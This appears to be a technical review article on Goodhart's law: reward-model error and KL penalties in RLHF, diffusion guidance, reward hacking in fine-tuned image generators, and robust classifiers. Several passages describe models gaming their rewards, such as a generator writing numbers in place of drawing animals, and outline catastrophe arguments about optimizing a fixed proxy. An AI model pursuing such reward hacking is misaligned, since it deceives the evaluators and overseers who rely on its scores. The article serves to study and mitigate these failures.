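The KL penalty in RLHF is meant to limit the damage from errors in the reward by keeping the policy close to where it started. But when rewards are heavy-tailed, a tiny change in the policy can raise the average reward enormously. Suppose one response in 10^12 scores above a million, as in the 1/x² example. If training raises the frequency of such responses to one in 100,000, it adds at least 10 points to the average reward, with a KL divergence of only about 0.00015 nats. If the rewards were standard normal, the same 10-point increase would require a KL divergence of at least 50 nats.

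Kwa and colleagues prove the general result that if the reward has a heavy tail and a finite mean under the starting policy, then for any target reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy exceeds the target while staying within the limit. If the true value is light-tailed, its average hardly changes, because nearly all responses are the same as before. The reward can therefore grow without bound while the true value stays about where it started, which they call catastrophic Goodhart. "Catastrophic" overstates the result, since the policy is useless but no worse than the original.

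The proof assumes that the reward depends only on the finished text, as is usual in RLHF, but not that the error and the true value are independent. It shows that such policies exist, but whether training finds one depends on how the training proceeds. Kwa and colleagues also prove a more favorable result. If the error and the true value are light-tailed and independent, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the true value without limit.

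Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in the two public reward models they tested, although one of the tests was ambiguous. The highest-scoring text they found with a gradient-based search was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence from the original model and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Yet Gao and colleagues found that strong optimization against a reward model lowers the true objective. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the reward model's errors depend on the true value, so that the same features raise the score and make the response worse.

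Capping the reward would prevent this kind of catastrophic Goodhart, but it wouldn't prevent fooling images, whose scores are already capped at 100%. The searches that produced those images had no KL penalty, so an image of static incurred no greater penalty than a photograph.

### When the proxy leaves something out

A proxy can also fail without any random error because it omits something people care about. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* studies a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which several good features of the world compete for limited resources. The proxy counts only some of the features. At the proxy's maximum, every feature it leaves out is at its lowest possible level, because if one were higher, reducing it would free resources for a feature the proxy counts.

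In Neth's example, the true value is the sum of happiness, x, and beauty, y, and limited resources keep 2^x + 2^y at or below 20. The best choice is about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Maximizing happiness alone gives about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. That total is worse than starting with 3 of each, which gives 6, but slightly better than starting with 2 of each, which gives 4.

Harm therefore depends on the starting point, and Neth proposes two conditions to capture this:

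- Minimal Balance: every state with the highest true value keeps at least one omitted feature above its minimum. Maximizing the proxy then misses the best result, though it may still improve on the present.
- Actual Balance: some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present. Maximizing the proxy then ends in a worse state than today's.

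Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell used a different condition, compactness. Neth argues that it is too weak, because it guarantees harm only if some omitted feature can fall low enough, and also too strong, because it excludes any scale of value with a worst possible level. Neth's own conditions avoid these problems, but they describe only where optimization ends and don't show how soon the harm begins.

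The judge in this model gives no weight to some features that matter, whereas the judge in the linear example gave weight to directions that didn't. Fooling images show both mistakes. Static scores high because of meaningless weights, while a picture full of fox ears leaves no room for the rest of the fox.

A search that starts from static can't meet Actual Balance, since a picture that shows nothing can hardly get worse. The resulting fooling images are wasted effort rather than damage. Borji's altered photographs are closer to the harmful case because they began as clear pictures, though the search for a high score was not all that damaged them.

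### Catastrophe and the limits of specification

Some people go further and argue that any sufficiently capable optimizer would lead to disaster. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) defines a catastrophe as a result below some threshold between two baselines. The first is a robot controlled by an untrained network, which would probably fall over and lie there, useless but harmless. The second is a superintelligent robot pursuing a randomly chosen goal, which would be far more dangerous because it could rearrange the world to suit that goal.

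They then ask how much a fixed proxy must encode about the true goal to keep a perfect optimizer above the threshold. Their theorem gives a minimum number of bits:

bits ≥ D / q

Here q is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome. D is the KL divergence, in bits, between two weighted coins. One lands heads with a probability equal to the safety threshold, and the other with a probability slightly above the average value of pursuing an unrelated goal. D is large when pursuing an unrelated goal almost never produces anything good. Dividing by q raises the requirement further, because the proxy has to identify many good outcomes in case most are impossible.

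The minimum can be large or modest, depending on the inputs. With a threshold of 0.5, a probability of 0.001 for the second coin and a q of one in a billion, it is about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is a manageable amount of data. Marklund and colleagues argue that realistic cases need vastly more, because they estimate that describing a single outcome might take terabytes and that a safe proxy might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

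The theorem also assumes that the true values of different outcomes are independent and identically distributed, and unrelated to which outcomes are possible, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. A classifier trained under these conditions could not label new photographs. Marklund and colleagues relax the assumption by allowing perfect generalization within groups of similar outcomes and none between groups, and they argue that the requirement may stay just as large. Real judges fall somewhere in between, as AlexNet did when it generalized to new photographs but not to static. Although the theorem describes one way to fail precisely, it is therefore weak evidence about how likely a learned judge is to fail that way.

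It also applies only to a frozen judge and an optimizer of unlimited skill. Marklund and colleagues prove that weaker optimization can be useful. If some uninformed policies are better than others, then with even a tiny amount of information about the goal, optimizing some proxy with a strong enough KL penalty beats acting without information. They also suggest updating the proxy during use as a possible remedy.

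### Which variants of Goodhart's law apply?

Static that scores as a lion is mainly an extremal failure. *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse* gives a small example of this kind of failure. Let U be a whole number from 0 to 1,000, and let V equal U except that V is 0 when U is 1,000. The two are almost perfectly correlated, but the option with the highest U has the lowest possible V. The example involves no random error, and a sample that missed 1,000 would not reveal the exception. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional error to interpolation and extremal error to extrapolation, and notes that extremal error is harder to anticipate because behavior changes sharply.

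The CPPN pictures also show a causal failure. Starfish photographs often contain blue water, so blue is evidence of a starfish, but making the background blue does not add a starfish to the picture. Regressional error matters less, since it cannot explain why a picture with no visible object scores higher than most photographs.

The search only optimizes the score, so "adversarial" does not describe it. But if someone uses the same picture, unchanged, to get past a security camera, the failure becomes adversarial because of that person's aims.

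An adversary can work around safeguards that a plain search would never encounter. Borji's search defeated the detector only after he added it to the objective, whereas a person trying to fool the system could have looked for the detector unprompted. Gao and colleagues make a similar distinction for language models, calling a policy "adversarial" if it actively manipulates the proxy. They thought their models were too weak to do this, and they warn that their measurements might not hold for models that can.

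## Why does classifier-guided image generation produce recognizable pictures?

Classifier guidance steers a diffusion model, a type of image generator, with the same kind of gradient that can produce fooling images. The results are usually recognizable because the diffusion model supplies the information about p(x) that a classifier lacks.

### How a diffusion model makes a picture

A diffusion model is a neural network that learns to predict the random noise mixed into real pictures. The amount of noise varies from a little to so much that the picture is no longer visible. To make a new picture, the sampler starts from pure noise, uses the network's prediction to remove a small part of it, usually adds a little new noise, and repeats these steps, often hundreds of times, until a clean picture is left.

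The predicted noise also shows how to make a picture more probable. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, use the relation

∇ log p(x) = −(predicted noise) / σ

Here ∇ means the gradient with respect to the picture, x is the noisy picture, p(x) is its probability at that noise level, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Subtracting the predicted noise therefore moves the picture in the direction that raises its probability fastest, and the network never has to calculate p(x).

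### Adding the classifier's gradient

Suppose someone wants a picture of a starfish from a diffusion model that knows nothing about labels. They need to sample from p(x|y), the distribution of pictures that have the label y. Bayes' rule gives

p(x|y) = p(x) × p(y|x) / p(y)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The term log p(y) disappears from the gradient because it doesn't depend on the picture, which leaves

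∇ log p(x|y) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(y|x)

The diffusion model supplies the first term and a classifier supplies the second. A fooling-image search keeps only the second.

Classifier guidance usually multiplies the classifier's gradient, g, by a scale s before adding it to the diffusion model's term. The sum is the gradient of the logarithm of p(x) × p(y|x)^s. At s = 0 the classifier has no effect, at s = 1 the formula is Bayes' rule, and at larger values the classifier's confidence counts for more. At each step, the diffusion model proposes a normal distribution for the slightly cleaner picture, with mean μ and variance Σ. Guidance moves the mean to μ + sΣg.

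A good prior strongly favors recognizable objects over meaningless patterns, but a high enough guidance scale s can overcome it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in a thousand unguided pictures is a recognizable starfish, which the classifier labels with 90% confidence. Suppose also that one in a million is a meaningless pattern that it labels a starfish with 100% confidence. At s = 1, the target distribution contains 900 starfish for every meaningless pattern, and at s = 10 it contains about 350. At s = 100, the patterns outnumber the starfish by about 38 to 1.

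### What a larger scale does

Dhariwal and Nichol first tried a guidance scale of s = 1 with a generator trained without labels. The classifier gave the pictures about 50% confidence in the intended class, but they did not visibly belong to it. Optimizing the score harder, by raising the scale, increased the confidence to nearly 100% and made the pictures meant to show corgis look much more like corgis.

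They measured quality in three ways. Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the features of generated and real pictures, and a lower value means they are more alike. Precision is the share of generated pictures that fall within the range of the real ones, so it measures fidelity. Recall is the share of real pictures that fall within the range of the generated ones, so it measures diversity. These are the results for 256 by 256 ImageNet pictures:

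| Generator | Scale s | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without labels | No guidance | 26.21 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Trained without labels | 1 | 33.03 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Trained without labels | 10 | 12.00 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Trained with labels | No guidance | 10.94 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Trained with labels | 1 | 4.59 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Trained with labels | 10 | 9.11 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

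For both generators, increasing the guidance scale s from 1 to 10 raised precision and lowered recall, meaning the pictures became more typical of their class and less varied. For the generator trained with labels, the loss of variety outweighed the gain in fidelity, so the FID got worse. Dhariwal and Nichol report that they could raise the scale tenfold without producing adversarial examples.

FID is itself a proxy, because its features come from an image classifier. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) points out that classifier guidance can be interpreted as a gradient-based adversarial attack on a classifier, so some of the improvement in classifier-based measures such as FID might not be real. The paper's method, now the standard form of guidance, replaces the classifier's gradient with the difference between two noise predictions, one made with the label and one without. It also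 produced very realistic pictures, so the realism of guided pictures doesn't depend on attacking a separate classifier.

### The same target as a KL-penalized reward

Classifier guidance and reward training with a KL penalty aim at distributions of the same form. Let π be the trained model's distribution, π₀ its starting distribution and r(x) the reward for output x. Training with a penalty of strength β maximizes

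average of r(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Han, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, give the standard solution:

π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective equals β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*). KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best choice of π is π*.

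Let the starting distribution be p(x) and the reward be r(x) = log p(y|x), the logarithm of the classifier's confidence. If the KL penalty has strength β = 1/s, where s is the guidance scale, the factor exp(r(x)/β) becomes p(y|x)^s. The optimum is then proportional to p(x) × p(y|x)^s, which is the target of classifier guidance. Raising the guidance scale therefore changes the target in the same way as weakening the KL penalty, and a scale of 10 corresponds to a penalty of strength 0.1.

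Because the logarithm of a confidence can't exceed zero, guidance is safe from the unlimited rewards behind Kwa and colleagues' result on heavy tails.

In practice, guided sampling only approximates the target. Dhariwal and Nichol note that sampling each step exactly is usually intractable, so they assume that the classifier's gradient hardly changes over one small step and sample from the shifted normal distribution instead.

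A guidance scale s other than 1 adds another error. Suppose a noisy picture is equally likely to become a clear starfish, with a "starfish" confidence of 1, or a clear library, with a "starfish" confidence of 0. A classifier trained on noisy pictures should give the noisy picture a confidence of 0.5, and guidance at s = 10 weights it by 0.5^10, or about 0.001. The exact target would raise the two final confidences to the tenth power before averaging them, which gives a weight of 0.5. Guidance therefore steers away from ambiguous noisy pictures much more strongly than the exact target requires.

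Zhao and Schwing (2025), in *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective*, observed this kind of steering in one-dimensional experiments, where guidance pushed samples away from the boundary between classes. They also found a gap between guided sampling and a model trained directly with labels, which they attribute to the assumption that noise is added the same way for every label. Standard diffusion models do add noise that way, so errors in the trained networks and the normal approximation seem more likely causes.

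Reward training needs an approximation too, because developers usually can't calculate the KL divergence between distributions of finished pictures. They instead add up the divergences of the individual denoising steps, as *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2026) explains. The sum is never smaller than the divergence between finished pictures, so it can penalize changes that don't affect the result.

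### Why the guiding classifier needs noisy training pictures

Guidance applies the classifier to half-finished pictures, most of them full of noise. Training only on clean photographs would leave such pictures out, so Dhariwal and Nichol trained their classifier on pictures with the same kinds of noise used to train the diffusion model.

Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues (2024), in *GradCheck*, tested how much it matters whether the classifier is trained on noisy pictures. They trained a diffusion model on small synthetic pictures of four kinds of sports ball on a white background, and two classifiers of the same design, one on clean pictures and one on noisy ones. Both classifiers were more than 99% accurate on clean pictures. On noisy pictures, the noise-trained classifier was right 64.1% of the time and the clean-trained one 26.65%, barely better than guessing.

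The clean-trained classifier's guidance also kept changing direction. Its gradients at successive steps were almost at right angles to each other, as random directions would be in a space with so many dimensions. Applying the classifier to the diffusion model's single-step estimate of the finished picture helped, as did smoothing the gradients over successive steps with Adam, a method normally used to train networks.

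| Guiding classifier | FID | Pictures the same classifier labeled as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on noisy pictures | 26.6 | 96.9% |
| Trained on clean pictures | 126.5 | 15.6% |
| Clean-trained, with one-step estimates | 103.3 | 39.1% |
| Clean-trained, with one-step estimates and smoothing | 24.3 | 85.9% |

The classifier that guided the bad pictures in the second row rarely gave them the intended label, so they are not fooling images. The guidance damaged the pictures without raising the score. With one-step estimates, the gradient passes back through the diffusion model as well as the classifier, so it favors changes that affect the estimated clean picture. However, each row is based on only 64 pictures, and the classifier that guided them was also used to grade them.

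Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025) reported similar results from a larger experiment on photographs of faces in *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*. The accuracy of a clean-trained classifier for the label "female" fell to chance within the first quarter of the noise levels, and its raw gradients pushed the process so far off course that it produced no usable pictures. The same classifier worked well with one-step estimates and a running average of past gradients. Compared only with real photographs of the target class, the guided pictures had an FID of 13.9, based on about 50,000 pictures, which was better than with a noise-trained classifier.

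Training the classifier on noisy images makes its gradients useful, but in every setup this class-specific FID eventually got worse as the scale rose, because the guidance overpowered the diffusion model. Training a classifier to resist deliberately misleading changes to images can also improve its gradients.

### How fine-tuning wears the prior away

Guidance leaves the diffusion model's weights unchanged, so the prior does not weaken as the model generates more pictures. Fine-tuning the generator against a fixed reward model, as in RLHF, does change the weights that contain the prior. Without a KL penalty or some other restraint, the search starts at the original generator but is not kept close to it.

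Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) give an early example in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*. They treated each denoising step as a decision and rewarded the finished picture. One reward came from LLaVA, a vision-language model that assessed how well a picture matched its prompt. When the prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to write the number in the picture instead of drawing that many animals. The reward rose even though the number of animals was visibly wrong.

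Black and colleagues also rewarded an image generator for making pictures that were hard to compress, and by the end of training it produced noise. The reward was file size rather than a learned judge's score, but the result shows that fine-tuning can make a good generator stop producing recognizable pictures. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) reports a milder effect with learned rewards. Methods that fine-tune a generator with the reward model's gradient often produced over-detailed pictures with fine-grained noise.

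More recently, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how much a KL penalty helps. In *Flow-GRPO*, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a text-to-image model that uses flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. One reward, GenEval, applies fixed rules to an object detector's output to check whether a picture has the right objects in the right numbers, colors and positions. The researchers then gave the models a separate set of prompts and graded the pictures with DeQA, a learned measure of image quality, and ImageReward, a model of human preferences.

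| Model | GenEval | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.63 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuned without a KL penalty | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| Fine-tuned with a KL penalty | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |

Both fine-tuned models reached the same reward, but image quality fell sharply only in the model trained without the penalty. Training took longer with the penalty. The detector is a learned judge, but the rules applied to its output are not learned. Two other learned judges, rather than people, rated image quality.

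Liu and colleagues also used PickScore, a reward model trained on human preferences. Without the penalty, the quality scores stayed steady, but the pictures converged on a single style, and different random starting points gave nearly identical results. The steady scores are only weak evidence that quality was preserved, because the measures probably overlap with PickScore, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. The penalty preserved variety and reduced the reward only slightly.

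The strength of the penalty also matters. *DeRaDiff* (2026) compares versions of SDXL, an earlier Stable Diffusion model, trained with different values of β. It treats the version with β = 2000 as sound and describes those with β of 750, 500 and 250 as mildly, moderately and severely reward-hacked, with drastic changes in contrast and color. It measures the damage by the FID between each version and the β = 2000 model, which reflects how much the pictures changed but not how much people disliked them.

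A strong penalty slows learning. In *GARDO* (2025), a KL penalty reduced reward hacking, but the model scored only 0.72 on GenEval after 400 training steps. *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual penalties are unreliable and instead ties the generator to a set of training data.

In theory, the KL-penalized optimum can't produce anything to which the starting model assigns zero probability. Han and colleagues argue that fine-tuning often breaks this rule in practice, because many methods drop the constraint and change the generator's steps directly. In their toy example, training on preferences moved samples toward the preferred region but also off the curve where the original model placed them. They accept that leaving the original range can be useful when the starting model is weak.

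As the generator changes, its pictures also drift from the reward model's training data. *HPSv3++* (2026) gives this drift as a cause of reward hacking with frozen judges.

### Errors that the prior lets through

A prior can only discount improbable pictures. Suppose a generator draws starfish and sand dollars equally often, and a faulty classifier assigns the label "starfish" 90% confidence for sand dollars but only 80% for real starfish. Under the guidance formula, sand dollars make up 53% of the results at s = 1, 76% at s = 10 and 99.7% at s = 50. Even a perfect prior wouldn't correct this error, because both kinds of picture are ordinary.

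The result depends heavily on the judge. When Zhao and Schwing guided the same generator from the same starting noise with two different classifiers, the samples took completely different paths, and many of those guided by the weaker classifier ended in the wrong class. In the 2025 study of faces, guidance toward "female" slightly altered male faces by adding features that the classifier associated with women, and the faces still looked natural.

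Fine-tuned generators also exploit a reward's errors on fairly ordinary pictures. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained Janus-Pro, a non-diffusion image generator, with several fixed rewards. Each reward led to pictures with distorted or duplicated objects, such as bent tennis rackets and extra limbs. Training on HPS, a reward that models human preferences, raised the HPS score, while measures of whether the picture matched the prompt fell.

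They then made 202 pairs of pictures, each with one that people had judged free of such faults and one that had them. HPS scored the fault-free picture higher in only 53% of the pairs, and a widely used aesthetic score did so in 42%. These judges therefore put little or no pressure on the generator to avoid malformed objects. Training with HPS still improved realism on a separate benchmark, where the trained model scored 0.45 against the original's 0.36.

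Hong and colleagues reduced the problem by adding another judge. They used about 200 example pictures to refine the instructions for a vision-language model that checks for malformed objects. The model ranked the better picture higher in 80% of pairs. When they added its score to the HPS reward, realism rose from 0.45 to 0.58. The prior makes high-scoring nonsense improbable, but correcting the judge's errors on plausible pictures requires a better judge.

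## Does making an image classifier robust change what the search finds?

Making a classifier robust often changes what the search finds. Plain gradient ascent against a classifier trained to resist misleading changes can produce pictures that people recognize, while the same search against an ordinary classifier produces noise. But the result depends partly on where the search starts, and searches from pure noise still find many unrecognizable pictures that robust classifiers accept.

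### How adversarial training works

The main way to make a classifier robust is adversarial training. Nguyen and colleagues collected fooling images, trained a new network on them and then searched again. Adversarial training instead runs a new search at every training step, against the network as it is at that moment. It chooses the weights that minimize

average over photographs of [ max over δ in S of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

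Here x is a photograph, y is its correct label and f is the classifier. L is the loss, which is large when the classifier gives the correct label a low confidence. δ is a perturbation, or change to the picture, and S is the set of permitted perturbations. The inner search is for the perturbation that makes the loss largest, and the outer search is for weights that keep that loss small.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used a typical version on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. No pixel value could change by more than 8 brightness levels out of 255. Leaving out some refinements, each training step goes as follows:

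1. Add a small random perturbation to each picture in a batch.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, and move every value 2 levels in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Pull back any value that is now more than 8 levels from the original.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been ten rounds.
5. Adjust the weights to make the correct labels more likely for the altered pictures.

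The inner search makes a training step about nine times as expensive as usual.

Other experiments limit the total distance between the original and altered pictures. This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) puts the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs at about 130. A common training limit is 3, which changes each pixel value by about 2 brightness levels if the change is spread evenly.

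Adversarial training uses slightly altered photographs that keep their original labels. None of them are fooling images, so any effect on fooling images is a side effect.

### Pictures from a robust classifier

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet to withstand image changes up to a distance of 3, then searched for pictures that it scored highly. Each search started from a blurry picture in roughly the right colors, drawn at random from a normal distribution fitted to low-resolution photographs of the target class. It took 60 gradient steps and stayed within a distance of 40 from the starting picture. The resulting pictures resembled their target classes, although the classifier was only 45% accurate on ordinary photographs.

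In another test, with a robust classifier for nine broad classes of animal, the researchers started from photographs and allowed changes up to a distance of 300, more than twice the typical distance between photographs. The results still came to look like the target class, so the distance limit was not what kept the pictures recognizable.

The researchers used FID and the Inception Score to compare their ImageNet pictures with those from BigGAN, a leading GAN at the time. The Inception Score is high when another classifier labels the pictures confidently and the labels are varied.

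| Source of pictures | Inception Score (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Real training photographs | 331.9 | not given |
| Search against a robust classifier | 259.0 | 36.0 |
| BigGAN | 233.1 | 7.4 |

Santurkar and colleagues say the two measures conflict because their pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which often mislead other networks too. The pictures probably made the second classifier more confident than their realism justified. FID is more believable here, and BigGAN did far better on it.

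The same effect appears with another way of making classifiers robust. Randomized smoothing replaces a classifier's score for a picture with its average score over many noisy copies:

smoothed score(x) = average of f(x + noise)

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, repeated the searches on a smoothed ResNet-50, which averages its output over noisy copies of a picture, and also got pictures that resembled the target classes. The underlying network was trained on noisy photographs, without adversarial training. The searches tended to produce one coherent object when more noise was added, and features of the object scattered around the picture when less was added. More noise also made the classifier less accurate.

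The pictures often lacked overall structure. One synthesized solar dish was made of several overlapping dishes, much like the repeated fox ears in the 2014 pictures. Robust training also leaves some misleading associations in place. One of Santurkar and colleagues' robust classifiers, trained to tell horses from zebras, seems to have linked horses with blue sky, and the search failed to turn zebras into plausible horses.

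### Why the gradients look more natural

Researchers call the effect "perceptually aligned gradients", because following the gradient changes a picture in ways that make sense to people. The earlier linear example suggests why robust training might cause it. In that example, the squared weights add up to 1.00 for the familiar directions and 3.96 for the untested ones, in which natural images never vary. An attacker who can move a picture a distance of 1 in any direction can lower its score by at most the square root of their total, √(1.00 + 3.96), or about 2.23. Setting the untested weights to zero cuts this to 1.00 without changing the score of any natural image. Adversarial training therefore strongly favors removing those weights, and once they are gone, gradient ascent can move only in familiar directions.

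Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, develop this idea for real networks. They picture natural images as a thin, curved surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible images. A classifier has off-manifold robustness if noise that pushes an image off the surface changes the output less than noise that moves the image along it. They argue that robust training produces this property because a classifier can ignore changes off the surface without losing accuracy, but not changes along it.

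Srinivas and colleagues also prove that, for very small noise, off-manifold robustness is equivalent to having gradients that lie mostly along the surface. In the linear example, both properties depend on the share of the squared weights that belongs to untested directions, which is 80%. The theorem is therefore close to a restatement. The harder question is whether robust training makes networks less sensitive off the surface, and they have experimental evidence that it does, but no proof.

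One experiment compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 with several methods and increasing amounts of robustness. At first, sensitivity to noise off the image manifold fell, while sensitivity to changes along the manifold stayed about the same. The gradients also became more similar to a diffusion model's estimate of which changes make a picture more probable for its class. With still stronger robust training, the networks became insensitive to changes along the manifold too, their accuracy fell sharply, and their gradients became less natural again.

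The theory also suggests why the pictures lack overall structure. Srinivas and colleagues show that even a perfect classifier's gradient covers only the parts of a picture that help tell the classes apart. Nothing in that gradient makes a search get the rest right or stop at one solar dish.

### Guiding a diffusion model with a robust classifier

A diffusion model can supply the missing structure. In *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022) replaced the ordinary classifier in Dhariwal and Nichol's guidance method with an adversarially trained one. They argue that ordinary training leaves gradients unreliable, citing a proof that a classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. Adversarial training prevents this because its attacks follow the gradient, so changing the gradient changes the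 loss.

Like Dhariwal and Nichol, Kawar and colleagues added diffusion noise to each training picture. They then attacked it, stopping as soon as the attack fooled the classifier. Without early stopping, the attacks could have overwhelmed the network at the start of training. They used the best guidance scale they had for each classifier, 1 for the robust one and 0.5 for the ordinary one, on 128 by 128 ImageNet pictures:

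| Guidance | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.91 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Ordinary classifier | 2.97 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Robust classifier | 2.85 | 0.82 | 0.56 |

People also compared 200 pairs of pictures, each pair made from the same noise and label. Of 5,018 answers, 40.4% favored the robust classifier's picture, 32.4% favored the ordinary one's and the rest expressed no preference. The improvement is real but small, probably because the diffusion model already prevented most meaningless patterns. Robustness makes much more difference when the classifier is used without a diffusion model.

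Researchers still use the method. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites it as a reason to train a classifier adversarially. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses robust networks to find meaningful changes to pictures, citing the off-manifold explanation.

### Changes that also affect people

If a robust classifier's score depends on features people use, small changes that mislead it might also mislead people. Gaziv and colleagues tested this with an ordinary ResNet-50 and three adversarially trained versions. They altered photographs of animals to change each network's answer, then showed people the altered photographs for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose among nine categories.

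Changes designed against the ordinary network hardly affected people's answers. With changes of size 30 designed against the network trained at a limit of 3, people chose the original category only about 10% of the time. Random changes of that size don't affect people. When the researchers aimed for a particular wrong category, people chose it about 60% of the time, while guessing would give about 11%. Blending in a real photograph of the target category, up to the same distance, had almost no effect.

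People and the robust network therefore share sensitivities that nobody had found by looking at photographs. The match is incomplete, since people typically needed changes about twice as large as a second robust network did. It is also debatable whether people were making mistakes. If a search uses the limited changes available to it to paint cat features over a dog, "cat" may be a reasonable answer.

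The forced choice probably overstates how well people recognized the pictures, as it did in Zhou and Firestone's experiment. When Gaziv and colleagues started from random noise instead of a photograph, people chose the target category 70% of the time, even though the pictures for some categories were often unconvincing.

### Changing how the search stores the picture

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, got recognizable pictures from ordinary CLIP models without robust training. They stored each picture as a sum of layers at different resolutions, from a single pixel stretched over the whole picture to a full 224 by 224 grid, and adjusted all the layers at once. They also averaged the gradient over three CLIP models and 32 copies of the picture, each with a random shift and added random noise. After 100 steps, the search produced pictures of volcanoes, city scenes and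 national flags.

The layers matter because a coarse layer sums the gradients of many pixels. Suppose all 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 grid have gradients of the same size. If the gradients all point the same way, their sum is 50,176 times that size. If their signs are random, the sum is typically only about 224 times as large as a single gradient. The coarse layers therefore respond much more strongly to broad shapes than to static, so the search builds broad shapes first.

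The layered encoding is what Fort and Whitaker call a "multi-resolution prior", although it is built in rather than learned from photographs. Searching directly over pixels gave the usual static. Adding the shifts, noise and extra models brought some structure, and adding the layers brought coherent pictures. The prior is weak because the finest layer can still represent any picture, including static. It changes what the search finds first, so a much longer search might end differently.

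Averaging scores over noisy copies also changed the judge somewhat. It is a form of randomized smoothing, so the score was more robust than the one CLIP normally gives. Fort and Whitaker report that the augmentations and the layers work only together. An encoding that favors smooth, regular pictures can't be the full explanation either, since the CPPNs of 2014 also drew such pictures and most were unrecognizable. CLIP probably contains much more information than AlexNet about what scenes look like, and the layers and averaging make that information easier for a search to use.

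CLIP is still easy to exploit. Fort and Whitaker subtracted a multiple of the score for the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" to stop the search from writing the prompt's words in the picture. Black and colleagues saw the same kind of shortcut with LLaVA. Some CLIP models worked badly for no obvious reason, and quality varied between runs. The evidence for good quality is mostly example pictures, without a test of how often people recognize them.

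### Searches that go beyond the training limit

Robust training covers a small region around each photograph, but a search for a high score can start anywhere and go any distance. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, searched outside that region by starting from random noise and following the gradient until a network gave the target class at least 90% confidence. Robust networks usually give only 60–70% confidence to CIFAR-10 photographs they classify correctly, so these searches produced images that scored higher than typical photographs.

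They then estimated how many independent directions the accepted pictures varied in. CIFAR-10 pictures have 3,072 values, and those accepted by an ordinary network varied in about 3,060 directions, compared with roughly 10 to 20 for photographs of one class. The large figure is partly due to the noise the searches started from, but the network confidently accepted all of those pictures.

Across 18 networks, the pictures accepted by the more robust ones tended to vary in fewer directions. But even the most robust networks accepted vast numbers of pictures that people would not recognize. The pictures these networks accepted started to look right only for the few classes with the least variation.

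This seems to conflict with the recognizable pictures Santurkar and colleagues produced, but their searches began from a blur with the colors and rough layout of the class, which was a small prior. Gaziv and colleagues started from noise and got unconvincing pictures, which also suggests that the starting point matters, though differences in the networks and datasets may explain part of the gap.

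Robustness to one kind of change also carries over poorly to others. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes MultiRobustBench, which tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. In the worst case, accuracy was below random guessing. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 vision models on visible changes that leave the object recognizable, such as geometric patterns laid over a photograph. Training a ResNet-50 on some of these patterns helped with new shapes but not with new colors. Using ten times as much training data lowered the share of successful attacks by about 3 percentage points, and making the model ten times larger lowered it by about 13.

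### What robustness costs

Robust classifiers are less accurate on unaltered pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models published between 2018 and 2024 with ordinary ones. On ImageNet, the robust models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary models of the same design. The most robust CIFAR-10 model got 93.6% of unaltered pictures right, against 99.5% for the best ordinary model. When an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 levels, the robust model's accuracy fell to 75.3%.

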